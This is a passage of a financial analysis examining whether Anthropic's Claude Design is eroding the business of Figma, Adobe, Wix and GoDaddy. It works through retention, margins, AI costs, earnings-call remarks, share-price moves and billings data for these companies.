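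Even so, Figma raised its forecasts throughout the year. In November, it expected 2026 revenue of $1.497 billion to $1.499 billion, about $128 million more than it had expected before its May results. Subtracting the first three quarters leaves about $403 million in fourth-quarter revenue, up 33% from a year earlier. In each of the last four quarters, Figma's revenue beat the midpoint of its forecast range by 3.7% to 6.0%. A similar margin this time would mean growth of 38% to 41%, still slower than in the third quarter.

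### What existing customers spent

Net dollar retention measures how spending by existing customers changes. Figma takes every customer that paid more than $10,000 a year twelve months ago, adds up what those customers pay now, and divides by what they paid then. Customers who left count as zero. The figure was 136% at the end of 2025, 139% in March and 136% in June, so for every dollar these customers were spending in mid-2025, they were spending $1.36 a year later.

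Figma would not have retention of 136% if it were losing its customers to Claude Design, but the measure is slow and coarse and could miss an early shift. It counts AI credits as well as seats, so a customer that cut its seat spending from $100,000 to $90,000 and bought $20,000 of credits would show up as 110%. It leaves out customers that paid less than $10,000, and small teams can switch tools most easily. Figma also assumes that contracts due to expire within the next year will be renewed on existing terms, so a customer that has already decided to leave counts in full until its contract ends.

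If annual renewals are spread evenly over the year, only about a fifth of Figma's annual contracts came up for renewal between the launch and the end of June, and about 45% had by the end of September. The third-quarter figures are therefore a much better test than the second-quarter ones, but on the same assumption more than half of the annual contracts were still to come up for renewal, the last of them in spring 2027.

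The fall from 139% to 136% is small, and the earlier price rise could account for it. In March, Figma was comparing customers' spending with a time when hardly any of them had moved to the new prices, but by the time it used for June's comparison, some already had.

### Margins and the cost of AI

Figma's gross margin fell sharply before it recovered. Under standard accounting rules, it dropped from 91% in the first quarter of 2025 to 79% a year later. The cost of serving customers rose from $19.5 million to $68.7 million between those quarters, mainly because people were using more AI. Revenue grew 46% over the same period, but gross profit grew 27%.

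Analysts pressed Melwani on this in May. Alex Zukin of Wolfe Research asked whether the adjusted margin, then 82%, would stay above 80%. Melwani declined to commit to a minimum and said Figma was concentrating on growth and on gross profit in dollars.

In the next quarter, the cost of serving customers fell to $60.5 million while revenue rose, which lifted Figma's standard margin to 84% and its adjusted margin to 85%. By then, Figma was charging users who exceeded their credit allowance and sending simpler requests to cheaper models. The earlier decline therefore came more from AI costs than from price competition. If Figma had been cutting prices to keep customers, its margin would probably not have recovered so quickly.

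The company also makes large losses under standard accounting, mostly because it pays employees in shares. It lost $142.4 million in the first quarter and $81.3 million in the third. Share-based pay cost $169.0 million in the first quarter, more than the operating loss. A year earlier, before Figma was listed, it had cost $0.2 million.

### What Figma's management said about Anthropic

Analysts on Figma's May call asked twice about design tools from AI labs, according to the company's transcript (Figma, 2026). Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs asked how the tools would affect the industry. Dylan Field, the chief executive, answered that many new tools would complement Figma and others would be "more direct competitors".

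Billy Fitzsimmons of Piper Sandler then asked whether anything in the second quarter so far suggested a change in competition. Field replied that the call was about the first quarter, but said he could see no substantial effect from Google's tool. He did not say the same about Anthropic. "Obviously, we can't dismiss them," he said, because Anthropic can train its own models and combine them with its own products. Melwani added that the company was confident in its forecast.

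That difference may not mean much, because Claude Design was four weeks old and Google is a partner and large customer that Field had just praised. Still, if Field had seen no effect from Anthropic, he had a good opportunity to say so.

Field also said customers' attitudes to AI spending had changed. At first they felt they had to use AI, then they ranked employees by how much AI they used, and now some were setting limits because the bills had become large. These limits could help Figma if customers find Claude expensive too, but they could also hold back sales of the credits Figma is counting on for growth.

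### Why Figma's shares fell in November

Figma published its third-quarter results after trading closed on Wednesday 4 November. Revenue and adjusted earnings beat analysts' estimates, and the adjusted operating margin of 12% was about twice what analysts had expected. The shares fell 7% in extended trading, according to a CNBC report cited in EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026).

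Figma forecast fourth-quarter growth of about 33%, above the 28% analysts had expected. But the company was giving customers more AI credits for the same price, and Melwani told CNBC that this might reduce revenue in the near term. Figma's quarterly filing also showed the slower growth in large customers. Both gave investors who already doubted that Figma's growth would last new reasons for concern, regardless of their views on Anthropic.

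Figma's shares did much worse the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026) lists them at $18.73 in the early afternoon, down 10.4%, but that figure seems to measure from the day's opening price of $20.90. CNBC had Figma down about 41% for the year at Wednesday's close, which implies a close of about $22 and a fall of about 15% since then.

Much of the market fell with it. The S&P 500 lost 3.9% according to 24/7 Wall St., or 4.4% according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026), and the Nasdaq lost 5.5%. Compton (2026), in *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, linked the fall to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections and what they might mean for data centres. Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a collapse in shares tied to building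 AI data centres. Investors were now worried that AI companies would be held back, which was nearly the opposite of the fear in April.

Figma's shares fell about 10 percentage points more than the Nasdaq, roughly twice their normal daily move. They had already fallen 7% on Wednesday evening, before the market plunged, so the results probably caused a good part of the extra fall.

The decline continued for the rest of the month. The S&P 500 fell sharply again around 19 November, dropping 3.7%, and the Nasdaq lost the last of its gains for the year, according to Troise and Veiga (2026), in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*. At the end of the month, Figma was sliding towards its lowest price in a year despite the better forecast, according to Jadeja (2026), in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI*. Figma's shares lost about 20% from 4 November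 to 4 December, while the S&P 500 lost about 5% from 4 November to late November.

Figma's business grew while its valuation fell. In February, when Fortune put the company's worth at $12 billion, its market value was about 11 times its revenue for the past year. In early December, it was a little under 7 times.

### Adobe

It is hard to tell how much AI competition affected Adobe's share price around its June results. The company reported record revenue of $6.62 billion, up 13%, and raised its forecast for the year. *Adobe Tumbles 9% on CFO Exit, Downgrades* (Moadel, 2026) reported that the shares were down 9% at $198 on the morning of Friday 12 June. They had fallen 6% on Thursday. Adobe normally publishes earnings after trading closes, so Thursday's fall probably came before investors saw the results.

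Adobe's finance chief, Dan Durn, was leaving within days, and its chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, had signalled months earlier that he would step down too. Several analysts downgraded the shares, citing the changes in leadership and a shift towards "freemium" products, which offer a basic version free and charge for the rest. They feared that Adobe would earn less from each user.

The departures have no obvious connection with Anthropic. The freemium strategy may well be connected, because a company has more reason to give away a simple design tool when its rivals include one in an AI subscription. The downgrades therefore reflect both AI competition and other concerns, and nobody can divide the 9% fall exactly between them. Salesforce shares were down 3% that morning, which is a rough measure of how much of the fall Adobe shared with other software companies. That leaves about 6 points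 for Adobe's own news.

Narayen pointed to the success of Adobe's AI products. Annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) from the products Adobe calls "AI-first" had tripled to more than $500 million, but this was less than 2% of the company's total of $27.1 billion. These products had added roughly $330 million in a year, while Adobe's quarterly revenue was growing at a pace equivalent to about $3 billion a year, so around nine-tenths of the growth came from elsewhere. That is disappointing for anyone hoping AI will transform Adobe's sales, but reassuring about its older products, which were still growing.

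The shares then recovered far more than they had lost. MarketBeat's *Adobe (ADBE) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026) lists a close of $292.79 on 31 August, 48% above the price on the morning of 12 June. Anthropic had improved Claude Design in the meantime and stayed in the market, so a lasting change in the threat is unlikely to explain so large a swing.

Adobe's shares fell 6.7% on 4 September and were down to $233.17 by 29 September. Adobe published its third-quarter results that month, and on 16 September Anthropic opened Claude Design to users of its free plan. Either event could have contributed to the fall, but much of it came before both, and the change over nearly four weeks can't show which mattered more.

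Adobe's shares fell 1.85% on 14 April. They fell by more than that on seven of the 24 trading days to 4 September, according to MarketBeat. Adobe's next results are due on 9 December.

### Wix and GoDaddy

Wix had the worst single week of the four companies. Its shares fell 31% in the week it reported first-quarter revenue of $541 million. A fall that large is hard to attribute to one competitor. If the only cause had been a greater risk of AI halving Wix's value, investors would have had to raise their estimate of that risk by 62 percentage points within days. They were more likely reconsidering several things at once, such as Wix's growth, its profit margins and the money it had just spent buying back shares at much higher prices.

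Total revenue is also a weak test of displacement at Wix, because it combines two businesses that AI affects differently. When people want AI to do the work, Base44, the company's AI app builder, benefits, but the original website builder may lose new customers. Strong sales at Base44 could hide a decline in the older business for some time, and could also lower the company's margin, since a product that runs on AI costs more to supply than a website template. The number of new subscribers to the website builder would be a much better guide.

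GoDaddy's total revenue has a similar weakness, because domain renewals and hosting can keep it growing while fewer customers choose its website builder. The clearest warning would be a fall in the share of new domain buyers who also pay for a GoDaddy site, because it would mean that people still wanted websites but were making them elsewhere.

### Where lost customers would show first

Annual contracts make revenue one of the last figures to fall when customers start leaving a subscription business. New customers can choose another tool immediately, so their number should fall first. Existing customers might then drop some seats when they renew, or use the alternative to negotiate a discount.

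Any effect of Claude Design on Figma's sales is most likely to appear first among its smallest customers. At the end of March, before Claude Design was released, Figma had about 690,000 paid customers, 54% more than a year earlier, and more than twice as many new small teams were moving to a paid plan. Figma did not update either figure in the highlights of its August release. Companies often change which figures they promote, so the omission does not prove that growth slowed, but an update would have been the most useful evidence of Claude Design's effect.

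Figma regularly publishes the number of customers paying more than $10,000 a year. It had 15,218 such customers in March and 15,964 in June, each a little over 4,000 more than a year earlier. Annual percentage growth slowed between March and June only because a similar increase was being compared with a larger base.

In the third quarter, however, growth of 28% probably means that Figma had added around 3,600 large customers in twelve months, assuming their number grew evenly between June 2025 and March 2026. So the additions themselves had fallen by about a tenth. The fading price rise is again a plausible cause, because higher prices had pushed some existing customers over the $10,000 line without any extra purchases. Customers can also drop back below the line by cutting seats, and the published total doesn't separate these losses from a shortage of new large customers.

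Billings gave an even earlier warning. Many customers pay for a year in advance, and Figma records the part it has not yet earned as deferred revenue. Analysts estimate how much a company has billed in a quarter like this:

billings = revenue + increase in deferred revenue

Figma's year-on-year revenue growth rose from 46% in the first quarter to 48% in the second, but growth in its billings (revenue plus the change in deferred revenue) slowed from 44% to 34%. First-quarter billings were $365.8 million, including a $32.3 million increase in deferred revenue. Second-quarter billings were $369.2 million. Deferred revenue fell by $0.9 million that quarter, after rising by $26.5 million in the same quarter of 2025.

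This pattern could mean that customers are signing fewer or smaller annual contracts, but the growth of AI credits would also produce it if customers pay for them as they use them rather than in advance. Large contracts can also distort a single quarter. In the first quarter, one big technology company combined its separate subscriptions into a single agreement for more than 35,000 seats, one of the largest deals in Figma's history. A second or third quarter of weak billings would be stronger evidence that customers are signing fewer or smaller contracts.

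Seats per customer had not fallen by the middle of the year. Two-thirds of larger customers had added full seats by June, compared with just over 60% in the first quarter. Figma also reported that its largest customers added full seats about 70% faster if they had connected AI agents to Figma. That fits Field's view that agents bring more work to Figma, although companies that are expanding their design teams may simply be more likely to connect agents.

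Renewal prices are the hardest of these measures to observe, because Figma does not publish the discounts it gives. Retention would eventually fall if discounts became common, but customers' spending on credits could offset the discounts for a while. The extra credits Figma began giving away in November are the only visible sign of easier terms, and falling AI costs could also explain those.
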